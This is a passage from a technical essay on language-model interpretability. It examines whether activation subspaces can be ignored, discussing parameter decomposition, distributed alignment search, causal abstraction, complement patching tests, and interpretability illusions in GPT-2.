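Derivatives suggest that the output responds to far fewer directions on any one input. The averaged Jacobian mixes the responses to many inputs, but we can also compute the Jacobian $J(x)$ for a single input. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many different steering vectors have almost the same effect, because adding a vector from the kernel of $J(x)$ to a steering vector doesn't change the output to first order. The paper reports 57 singular values above a fixed fraction of the largest for a Llama model and 139 for a Qwen model, which it says leaves 94% and 86% of the dimensions with almost no effect.

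Those percentages imply a total of about 1,000 dimensions, but the same paper gives 2,000 to 8,000 as the usual number for an activation. The percentages may come from a sample of directions or outputs, which would also limit how many large singular values the measurement could find. The result is plausible for very small changes, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) describes a different kind of linear map for a single input. The method fixes the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the nonlinear part of each activation function at their values for that input. Everything else in the model is then linear, so one matrix per token reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. These matrices have very low rank, which Golden takes to mean that the model works in an extremely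 low-dimensional subspace on each input.

However, the output doesn't necessarily ignore the directions that such a matrix maps to zero. For example, suppose $f(a,b)=ab$, with $a=2$ and $b=3$. If we fix $b$ at 3, the linear map is $3a$, which gives the correct output of 6 and doesn't depend on $b$. But raising $b$ to 4 in the original function raises the output to 8. Similarly, changing a real activation can change the attention weights that the method holds constant. Golden says the map is accurate only at the input used to compute it, not at nearby inputs, and that every new input needs a new map.

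### Splitting weights into removable pieces

A more useful account would build the explanation for every input from one common set of parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to do this by dividing up the model's weights. They write each weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta ,$$

where each $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. When $W$ multiplies an activation $h$, subcomponent $c$ computes the single number $v_c^\top h$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the result. It therefore reads one direction and writes one direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because the model may represent more features than it has dimensions.

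A second network, trained together with the subcomponents, reads the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. If the importance is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent at that token should leave the model's output the same. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each subcomponent by

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le1 .$$

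A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder $\Delta$ always has an importance of 0. Each choice of the numbers $r_c$ gives a different combination of full and partial removals, and ideally no combination would affect the output.

### Why every combination matters

Removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose we split a weight of 1 into $1+1-1$, and call only the first piece important on English text and only the second important on French text. In either language, removing the two unimportant pieces leaves a weight of 1, so the output is correct. The split therefore seems to show separate English and French mechanisms, although the model has a single weight that works for both. But if we remove only the third piece, the weight becomes 2 and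 the output doubles.

In the extreme case, we could invent a separate piece for every input in the data. Each piece would give the correct output on its own input, and a final piece would make the sum equal to the real weights. We would learn nothing from this lookup table about how the model handles a new input. Requiring every combination of pieces to work rules it out, because restoring the pieces for other inputs would disturb the output.

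If the requirement holds, we can also combine explanations. The subcomponents that matter on either of two inputs together form a reduced model that works on both. The drawback is that two subcomponents that cancel each other out must both count as important, even though removing them together changes nothing.

Nobody can test every combination, so the training loss uses two kinds of sample:

$$L=\tfrac12L_{\text{adv}}+\tfrac12L_{\text{random}}+\beta_1L_{\text{imp}}+\beta_2L_{\text{freq}}+\beta_3L_\Delta .$$

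$L_{\text{random}}$ is the average KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with random values of $r_c$. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the same divergence, but with values optimized by gradient ascent to make it as large as possible. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without $L_{\text{adv}}$, it was much easier to find harmful combinations that random sampling had missed.

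The other terms keep the explanation simple. $L_{\text{imp}}$ sums $g_c^{\,p}$ over all subcomponents, with $p$ falling from 2 to 0.4 during training, so that the sum becomes closer to a count of the important ones. $L_{\text{freq}}$ penalizes one subcomponent that matters on half of all tokens more than two that each matter on a quarter, which discourages merging unrelated mechanisms. $L_\Delta$ keeps the remainder small.

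### How much the reduced model leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million. At a typical token, 205 had an importance above zero, or fewer than nine per matrix on average.

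The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the fraction of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What remains | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths for the unimportant part | 2.84 | 26.9% |
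| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using only the subcomponents with some importance, about 205 per token, raises the loss by 0.23 nats and the perplexity by 26%. That is a small increase for removing so many subcomponents, but it means the removed ones aren't exactly ignorable. Giving them random strengths harms predictions less than removing them, so together they still help the model predict.

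The worst combinations do far more damage. Using gradient ascent to search for harmful values of $r_c$ gave a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67, according to the web version of Bushnaq and colleagues' work.

They argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. Suppose 10,000 unused subcomponents each move a logit up or down by 0.01 at random. Their effects mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. If someone removes exactly the half that lower the logit, the rest raise it by 50. No one would choose that combination in a sensible experiment, and we wouldn't want to call all 10,000 subcomponents important because of it.

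This argument explains only part of the result. Bushnaq and colleagues made the search use the same values of $r_c$ for all 128 texts in a batch so that it couldn't exploit accidents of a single text, and it still found combinations that ruined the predictions. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they expect that better methods could achieve substantially more of it. So far, the unimportant subcomponents are approximately ignorable under typical removals, but not under all of them.

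### What selects the directions?

A single projection matrix is enough to describe a fixed ignorable subspace, and we can test it on new inputs. If we choose the subspace separately for each input, we can ignore much more, but a complete explanation must also include how we choose it.

Specifying which 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents are important at one token can take about 1,400 bits, whereas specifying the token itself takes about 16. We could avoid listing the subcomponents at each token if we had a simple rule for when each one matters. The trained network that assigns the importances is too large to count as a simple rule. It's an eight-layer transformer, and the sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the model it helps to explain.

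Many subcomponents seem to follow simple rules for when they matter. In the second layer, for example, one subcomponent of the key matrix matters at the word "it", and one in the value matrix matters at words such as "and", "or" and "but". Others matter at almost every token. A query subcomponent important at 96.7% of tokens and a key subcomponent important at 99.8% together make several heads attend to recent tokens.

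To check this more systematically, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. After they excluded importances below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP with a few active features at a time. They also repeated the method with the maximum number of subcomponents set from half to four times the original limit, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. If the method were creating narrow subcomponents for particular inputs, that number should have grown as the limit rose.

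The results may not carry over to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied the method to one matrix in each of three models and ran a similar test, in which a judge had to find the odd one out among five passages. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judge was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, but only 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B. Poor tuning might explain some of this, since Bushnaq and colleagues say that several settings usually need adjusting for each new model.

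Cao and colleagues propose an alternative that scored 57% to 68% on the same test. They train a sparse autoencoder together with the subcomponents and keep a subcomponent only when its matching feature is active, which keeps about 32 per token. This selection rule is easier to understand, but it provides less evidence about what the model ignores, because the training makes the subcomponents reproduce the matrix's own output, including anything that later layers would discard, and doesn't require removals to work in every combination.

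The two approaches can also be combined, because some matrices have few subcomponents that ever matter. In the second layer of the small model, the query, key and value matrices have 15, 48 and 226 subcomponents in use, so together they read at most 289 directions of the 768-dimensional residual stream. If the rest of those matrices can be removed, this attention block ignores a fixed subspace of at least 479 dimensions, although other blocks may still read it.

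### From weights back to activations

A subcomponent can be unimportant on an input even if the output is sensitive to the direction it reads, $v_c$. The activation may have no component along $v_c$ on that input, as with the dead weight directions discussed earlier. Removing the subcomponent then changes nothing, but adding $v_c$ to the activation could still change the output a lot.

The strengths $m_c$ never exceed 1, so the tests only reduce what a subcomponent adds. They don't show what would happen if the activation extended further along $v_c$ than it normally does, or in the opposite direction.

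Other subcomponents may read the same direction. Suppose a matrix has one subcomponent that reads $(1,0)$ and another that reads $(1,1)$. If we remove the $(1,0)$ subcomponent, the matrix still responds to the activation's first number through the other one. The directions that subcomponents read needn't be perpendicular, so removing a subcomponent isn't the same as projecting its direction out of the activation. Each subcomponent also belongs to only one matrix, so later blocks may still read that direction from the residual stream.

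A query matrix that takes 768 numbers as input and is reduced to nine subcomponents ignores at least 759 dimensions of its input exactly. The original matrix may still respond to changes in those dimensions because it contains all the other subcomponents.

The directions also depend on the training run. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the method with different random seeds and matched each reading direction to the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.52. It was 0.13 before training, so the runs find some of the same structure. Ordinary transcoders were more consistent, reaching 0.81 on a comparable measure. Several different sets of directions may explain the model about equally well, in which case we could not use any single set to determine which activation directions are ignorable at a given token.

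To find that out, we would have to change the activation itself. We could take the directions that no important subcomponent reads at a token, replace the activation's part in the subspace they span with the part from another text, and measure how much the original model's output changes.

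## Can training find the subspace that matters and leave the rest?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace until swapping it between two inputs changes the model's answer as a hypothesis predicts. A successful swap shows that the subspace can change the answer, but not that the output ignores the rest of the activation. To test that, we have to change the rest and check that the answer stays the same.

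### How DAS works

DAS starts from a hypothesis about how a model solves a task, written as a simple algorithm with intermediate variables. For example, if the task is to decide whether two statements are both true, the algorithm could store whether the first is true as $V_1$ and whether the second is true as $V_2$, then answer "true" only if both are true.

The method needs pairs of inputs, a base and a source. We run the algorithm on both, replace $V_1$ in the base run with its value from the source run, and note the new answer, called the counterfactual answer. If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), the answer changes from false to true. The network should also give the counterfactual answer after the corresponding change to its activation.

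To make that change, DAS multiplies the activation by a rotation matrix $R$ and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. Each variable gets one block, and an extra block holds the remaining coordinates. DAS copies the variables' blocks from source runs and rotates back:

$$h'=R^{-1}\Big(\Pi_0Rh_b+\sum_{j\ge1}\Pi_jRh_{s_j}\Big).$$

Here $h_b$ is the activation on the base input, $h_{s_j}$ is the activation on the source input for variable $j$, and $\Pi_j$ keeps the coordinates in block $j$ and sets the others to zero. Block 0, the extra block, always keeps its values from the base input.

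Training leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts $R$ to minimise

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log p(c_n\mid h'_n),$$

where $p(c_n\mid h'_n)$ is the probability that the network gives to the counterfactual answer $c_n$ after swap $n$. The usual score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the counterfactual one.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), who introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why the rotation helps. Earlier methods assumed that each variable had its own group of neurons and searched through possible groups. But in their small network for the two-statement task, both hidden neurons mix the two inputs. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neurons are

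$$h_1=0.94\,x_1-0.34\,x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34\,x_1+0.94\,x_2,$$

and the network answers "true" if $h_1+h_2>1.8$.

The base input $(0,1)$ gives the activation $(-0.34,0.94)$, and the source $(1,1)$ gives $(0.60,1.28)$. Copying $h_1$ from the source produces $(0.60,0.94)$, whose coordinates add up to 1.54, so the network wrongly answers "false". Copying $h_2$ instead also fails. But if we rotate the activation by 20 degrees, its coordinates become $x_1$ and $x_2$. Replacing $x_1$ with the source's value and rotating back gives $(0.60,1.28)$, whose coordinates add up to 1.88, and the network answers "true".

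In the original method, researchers have to try different block sizes, but Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size during training. Most versions still allow only rotations or other linear maps. This limit matters because, as *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) warns, unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm, so a successful alignment would tell us nothing about the network.

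### What a high score leaves open

Grant and colleagues treat the extra block as causally irrelevant, but *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes it as preserving information from the base input. If the answer depends on that information, the block is causally relevant.

The two-statement network shows the problem. Suppose we look only for $V_1$, so that the second rotated coordinate becomes the extra block. Swapping the first coordinate gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, so $V_1$ gets a perfect score. But if we replace the extra block for input $(1,1)$ with its value from $(1,0)$, the sum falls from 1.88 to 1.28 and the answer changes from true to false, so the extra block isn't ignorable. In fact, $V_1$ can get a perfect score only if the extra block matters, because the right answer after a swap depends on the base input's second statement.

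The test we need keeps the chosen subspace and replaces its complement, meaning everything perpendicular to it. If the columns of $P$ span the chosen subspace and $h_r$ is the activation on another input, the patched activation is

$$h'=PP^\top h_b+(I-PP^\top)h_r .$$

If the complement is approximately ignorable, the output should stay within a stated tolerance for many different inputs $r$. We should test this by replacing the whole complement at once rather than one direction at a time, though the test would still miss dormant directions.

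An ordinary DAS score can also serve as this test when the swapped variables fully determine the answer. The patched activation takes its chosen blocks from the sources and its extra block from the base, and the expected answer is the one the sources imply. If the model gives that answer, the base's extra block made no difference.

Both of Geiger and colleagues' main experiments use tasks of this kind. In one, a small network receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The two variables are whether each pair matches. In the other, BERT, an older language model, predicts whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. The variables are whether the sentences contain a negation and whether one of the differing words implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". The table lists the published scores along with the size of the extra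 block.

| Network | Dimensions per variable | Dimensions in the extra block | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of objects, layer 1 (16 dimensions) | 1 | 14 | 88% |
| | 2 | 12 | 97% |
| | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| BERT, layer 9 (768 dimensions) | 64 | 640 | 96% |
| | 128 | 512 | 99% |
| | 256 | 256 | 100% |

For pairs of objects, the two variables take up all 16 dimensions, so the perfect score can't show whether any directions are ignorable. The result for BERT is more useful because 256 dimensions, a third of the total, kept their base values when both variables were swapped, and the answer was still right. This suggests that the answer doesn't depend on how the activations vary along those dimensions.

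However, these scores are the best of three training runs and may combine swaps of one variable with swaps of both. They also measure only which of two labels the model chose, so its confidence could have changed a lot without affecting the scores. And BERT had received extra training on this one task, which could make much of its activation irrelevant to the label.

Many other uses of DAS look for a variable that only partly determines the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to find the carry when a model adds four-digit numbers. The learned blocks took up 2,137 and 2,102 of 4,096 dimensions in two versions of the model. We can't conclude that the model ignores the other half, because the correct digit depends on the digits being added as well as on the carry.

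The block sizes aren't good evidence of how many dimensions the carry needs, either. A carry is 0 or 1, so representing it should take far fewer than 2,000 dimensions. Both sizes are also close to half the space, as they would be if the boundary had started there and training had hardly moved it.

*MIB* (2025), a standard benchmark, evaluates an alignment by checking whether changing the aligned features has the same effect as changing the variables in the algorithm. Good results show that researchers have found features that work like the variables, but they don't show that the model's other features can be ignored.

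### When an explanation may leave a variable out

Causal abstraction is the theory behind DAS. It defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, assign each variable in the algorithm a group of the network's variables and put everything that remains in a "forgotten" group. With $L_i$ for the state of the network after intervention $i$, the algorithm is an exact description if

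$$\tau(L_i)=H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention considered. Here $\omega$ translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm's state after that change, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must match translating the change and then running the algorithm.

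The translation $\omega$ covers only changes to complete groups and excludes the forgotten group. The theory therefore allows us to leave out a variable, even one the output depends on heavily, if the algorithm still predicts the effects of changing the variables it includes.

One of their examples computes the larger of two positive numbers from three intermediate values:

$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad y_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),$$

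with the output $\tfrac12(y_1+y_2+y_3)$. Since $y_3$ always equals $x_1+x_2$, we can leave it out and write the output as $\tfrac12(y_1+y_2+x_1+x_2)$.

For the input $(7,3)$, the intermediate values are 4, 0 and 10, and the output is 7. If we set $y_1$ to 8, the original and the shorter description both give 9, so the description is correct. But if we replace $y_3$ with 2, its value on the input $(1,1)$, the original's output falls to 3. The output therefore depends on $y_3$, even though the shorter description can leave it out by computing the same contribution directly from the inputs.

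Exact agreement is rare in trained networks, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version. It requires a measure of how similar the two results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the similarities. IIA is the special case that scores each swap as 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise, then takes the average. We could replace the 0-or-1 score with the KL divergence, or the average with the worst case.

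This relaxes how closely the network and the algorithm must agree, but it still doesn't test the forgotten variables, because the distribution includes only interventions that $\omega$ can translate. A network can therefore score high on any of these measures even if its output depends on the forgotten variables.

We can still use the theory to claim that a part can be ignored if we add a variable to the algorithm. For claims about circuits, Geiger and colleagues use an algorithm with an input, an output and a switch. The switch records whether the connections outside the circuit are cut, and the claim is that cutting them doesn't change the behaviour. The interventions now include changes to the part we want to ignore, as in the complement test.

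### Tests that change the rest

Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, applies such a test to a network's components. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as resampling activations in ways that should preserve the model's behaviour if a hypothesis is correct. The method replaces the values on connections outside a circuit with values from random inputs, and those inside with values from inputs on which the hypothesised variable is the same. The second replacement tests whether anything the circuit carries besides that variable affects the output.

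The circuit tests on GPT-2 small described earlier are also complement tests, because they check whether the components outside a circuit affect the output. Zhang and colleagues resampled everything outside the circuit for choosing a name and found that it mattered little for the model's correct answers but did matter for its errors.

Gurnee and colleagues got similarly mixed results when they swapped parts of an activation outside J-space. The swaps had little effect on naming an item but more on answering two-step questions. They replaced only the part of one concept's representation that lies outside J-space, so replacing everything outside J-space could have had larger effects.

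*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that are active both when a model predicts an answer and when it writes out its reasoning. Removing these features lowered the answer's probability, while keeping only them largely restored it. The measure was

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{p_{\text{patch}}-p_{\text{zero}}}{p_{\text{base}}-p_{\text{zero}}},$$

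where the three probabilities are for the answer with only the chosen features, with the whole activation set to zero, and with no intervention. A recovery of 1 means that the chosen features restore the answer's full probability. This comes close to a complement test, and it suggests that much of the remaining activation isn't needed for the answer. But measuring one answer's probability can miss changes in the probabilities of other tokens.

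*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) represents a model's input as a list of concepts and uses a related criterion. Replacing an inactive concept's value with one from another case should not change the output. The criterion tests only one inactive concept at a time, so a model could satisfy it and still give a different output when several are replaced together.

*The Confidence Manifold* uses steering to test whether a direction affects the output, DAS to find how few dimensions carry the effect, and erasure (removing the subspace) to test whether the subspace is necessary. If erasure has a large effect, the output depends on something in the subspace, but it may also depend on something outside it.

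Erasure can at least show whether the complement contains another copy of the same information. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) erased a linear subspace for grammatical number, which distinguishes "runs" from "run", and this removed most of the information about number. For at least one concept, they could also use the subspace to control which word the model generated. Someone who only wants to explain how the model represents grammatical number might therefore leave out the complement. But the next word depends on much more than grammatical number, so the output as a whole still depends on the complement.

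### A subspace that encodes the model's prediction

DAS can also find a subspace that changes the answer correctly but doesn't encode the hypothesised variable. In BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a block that seemed to represent whether one word implies another. A second rotation, trained within that block, split it into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 98%. BERT had stored the words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. In the network for pairs of objects, by contrast, the block for whether the first pair matches didn't split into the objects' identities, since the score stayed near the 50% expected by chance.

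*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a study from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, found a more misleading case. It applied DAS to three language models as they judged whether arithmetic was correct. The resulting subspace seemed to encode arithmetic truth, because changing it could turn the models' wrong judgements into right ones. The study then trained probes on the subspace and tested them on new examples. The probes predicted the model's own judgement perfectly but did no better than chance at predicting whether the arithmetic was correct.

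The subspace therefore encodes the answer the model is about to give. If a model can answer only "correct" or "incorrect", reversing a wrong answer always makes it right, so a subspace that controls the model's answer can look like one that encodes the right answer.

Since the truth probe performed at chance, the models' judgements must have been almost unrelated to the truth on the test examples. If the judgements had usually been right, the probe could have beaten chance by reading them. The study gives good evidence about what this subspace contains, but it doesn't rule out that the models represent the truth elsewhere.

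The models' judgements improved when they reasoned step by step before answering, which the study attributes to the computation bypassing the subspace. If so, a subspace that controls the answer to one prompt may matter little when the same model reasons in writing first. Explaining only that subspace would also miss the part of the model that gets the arithmetic right.

Training on the model's answers may generally favour subspaces close to the output. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) trained 22-dimensional subspaces for arithmetic and compared them with the digits' unembedding vectors. For addition in text, their overlap with these vectors at layer 43 was about 42 times that of random subspaces.

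But part of the subspace also held number information that doesn't directly affect the digit scores. Removing the nine dimensions that the digits' unembedding vectors span left 13 dimensions. Using these 13 to match numbers between different kinds of arithmetic problems gave 75.5% accuracy, compared with 38.3% for random subspaces. So a trained subspace can contain both a representation of the number and the answer the model is about to give.

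### Finding subspaces without a hypothesis

DAS can only find variables that someone has thought of. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) uses only the activations. Its method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), looks for a rotation that divides the whole activation into subspaces that are as independent as possible.

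The idea is that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a". A model can store such features in one subspace, where each activation contains at most one of them, and store unrelated features in perpendicular subspaces. Within the right subspace, the activations lie along a few lines, so each has close neighbours. If we divide the space wrongly, unrelated features mix and the activations spread out.

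NDM rotates $N$ activations, divides the coordinates into $S$ blocks and finds each activation's nearest neighbour separately in every block. It then adjusts the rotation to minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^S\sum_{n=1}^N \operatorname{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big),$$

where $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in block $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour there. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole distribution, so concentrating the activations within each block also reduces the dependence between blocks.

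NDM chooses the block sizes by merging blocks. It starts with small blocks of equal size, at least 32 dimensions in the language-model experiments, and regularly estimates the mutual information between pairs of blocks, which measures how much one reveals about the other. NDM merges a pair if this value, divided by the pair's combined number of dimensions, exceeds a threshold, and then continues training. It stops when no pair is above the threshold. In an artificial model that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, NDM almost perfectly recovered the two subspaces.

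Huang and Hahn then ran five tests on GPT-2 small, using circuits that other researchers had described. They looked for the previous token in layer 4, the position of a sentence's subject in layers 6 and 8, the subject's name in layer 8, and the last two digits of a year in layer 9. In each test, they patched one subspace at a time from an input that differed only in that information. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the effects were. It is 0 if all the subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of it. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

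The table shows averages over the five tests. The second and third columns show inequality after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions or by its variance.

| Method | Effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Principal components, largest in the smallest blocks | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
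| Principal components, smallest in the smallest blocks | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Clusters of autoencoder features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

NDM clearly beats the simple baselines, but its advantage over clusters of autoencoder features comes almost entirely from the two adjusted measures. Without adjustment, the averages are nearly equal, and the clusters did better for the subject's position and name in layer 8. Huang and Hahn also chose NDM's settings by its results on these tests, which probably inflates its scores somewhat.

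They tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, on prompts that contradict a known fact. In one prompt, the model reads that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then has to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". It can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". Qwen copied the prompt's answer about 60% of the time.

Huang and Hahn changed the name in the prompt to disable one source of the answer at a time. Using an invented name in both places removed the stored knowledge, while using one only in the first place disrupted copying. They then patched one subspace at a time from runs on these altered prompts into the original run, at all token positions. In Qwen, patching a 256-dimensional subspace from the prompts without stored knowledge made the model copy the answer every time. Patching the same subspace from the prompts that disrupt copying didn't change how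 often it recalled the fact. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the reverse pattern. Gemma also had subspaces that mainly affected one source, whereas in the baselines the two effects usually rose and fell together.

These results suggest that NDM finds divisions that the models use, although nobody knows the full circuits for this task. But the output may still depend on a subspace that is independent of the others. In the toy model with output $x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+x_4$, suppose $x_1$ and $x_3$ vary independently. NDM could put them in separate subspaces, but it wouldn't show that the output depends on $x_1$ and ignores $x_3$, because its objective doesn't use the output. It also assigns every direction to some subspace, including any directions that later layers don't use.

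Independence could still make the complement test more reliable. Combining one subspace from one input with the rest from another can produce an activation that no real input would. If the two parts are independent, the combination has the same distribution as real activations. NDM only reduces the dependence between subspaces, so its combinations may still be somewhat unusual. We could use patching to find the NDM subspaces that affect a given output, then swap all the others at once and check whether that output stays the same.

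## When does an intervention on a subspace mislead?

Patching a subspace can change a model's output even if the model doesn't use that subspace on ordinary inputs. This can happen when the patched direction mixes an ignorable direction with a dormant one, or when training finds a direction whose effect the rest of the activation normally cancels. Often no input would produce the resulting activation, so the experiment shows how the model can behave, but not necessarily how it behaves on ordinary inputs.

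### The illusion in two dimensions

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the output is $x_2$. One input gives the activation $A=(1,0)$ and another gives $B=(-1,0)$. The two activations differ only in $x_1$, which the output ignores. The output depends on $x_2$, but $x_2$ is 0 on both inputs, so $x_2$ is dormant.

Now we patch $A$ into $B$ along the diagonal $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The activations extend $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ along $v$, a difference of $\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v=(1,1)$ to $B$:

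$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1, even though it is 0 on both inputs. The table compares this patch with others.

| Patched from $A$ into $B$ | Result | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| $x_2$ | $(-1,0)$ | 0 |
| $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,1)$ | +1 |
| $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,-1)$ | −1 |
| Everything | $(1,0)$ | 0 |

The inputs differ along the ignorable direction, and the dormant direction lets that difference affect the output. For a direction at an angle $\varphi$ to the $x_1$ axis, the output changes by $2\cos\varphi\sin\varphi=\sin2\varphi$, which is largest at 45°. Training a direction to have a large effect would therefore produce an equal mixture of the two.

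Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x,0,x)$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The signal passes through $h_3$, while $h_1$ is ignorable and $h_2$ is dormant. If we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the hidden numbers change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$ and the output becomes 5. Patching $h_3$ instead would also give 5.

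The complement test from the previous section doesn't detect this illusion. If we keep the value along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from input 1 and take everything else from input 5, the hidden numbers are $(3,-2,5)$ and the output is still 1. The complement contains $h_3$, but it looks ignorable because the patch also lowers $h_2$, which cancels the effect of the change in $h_3$ on the output. Patching $h_3$ alone would show that the output depends on it.

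### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the order of the names into the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use that order to copy the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier experiments had shown that it contributes little to the task.

They used DAS to train one direction in this MLP's hidden layer and one in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much patching reduced the gap between the two names' logits, and how often the model then chose the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

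| Patched | Reduction in gap | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, trained direction without its kernel part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction without its kernel part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the two-dimensional example. Its kernel part can't affect the output on its own, but removing that part eliminates about 70% of the effect of patching the direction. Patching the whole hidden layer slightly increases the preference for the right name. The direction's kernel part has a length of about 0.65 and the rest has a length of about 0.75, so the two contribute nearly equally to the direction. The order of the names shows up much more clearly along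 the kernel part than along the rest.

These results come from names and sentence templates outside DAS's training data, so overfitting doesn't explain them. The illusion also doesn't depend on the MLP's learned weights. When Makelov and colleagues replaced those weights with random matrices, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger.

They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. The down-projection can usually write any vector to the residual stream, so some direction in the hidden layer can reproduce the feature's effect. The down-projection's kernel is also so large that the part of the activations inside it usually distinguishes the inputs. Combining the first direction with a kernel direction that distinguishes the inputs gives a direction that seems to represent the feature.

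The evidence for the residual-stream direction is much stronger. The relevant kernel here is that of the query matrices of the three heads that copy the name, and removing the direction's component in that kernel barely weakens the effect. As another check, Makelov and colleagues computed the direction along which those heads' attention shifts fastest between the names, without training on the model's answers. Patching along this gradient direction reduced the gap by 111.5%. Its cosine similarity with the trained direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They recommend looking for subspaces in the residual stream, because no earlier component at that position can bypass it.

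### Editing a fact where the model may not store it

Makelov and colleagues found a similar result for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a trained direction in an MLP's hidden layer could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction in the kernel, and patching the whole hidden layer had almost no effect.

This may explain a puzzle about ROME, a method for changing a fact by editing an MLP's weights. Other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. It adds a rank-one matrix to the down-projection,

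$$W'_{out}=W_{out}+ab^\top,$$

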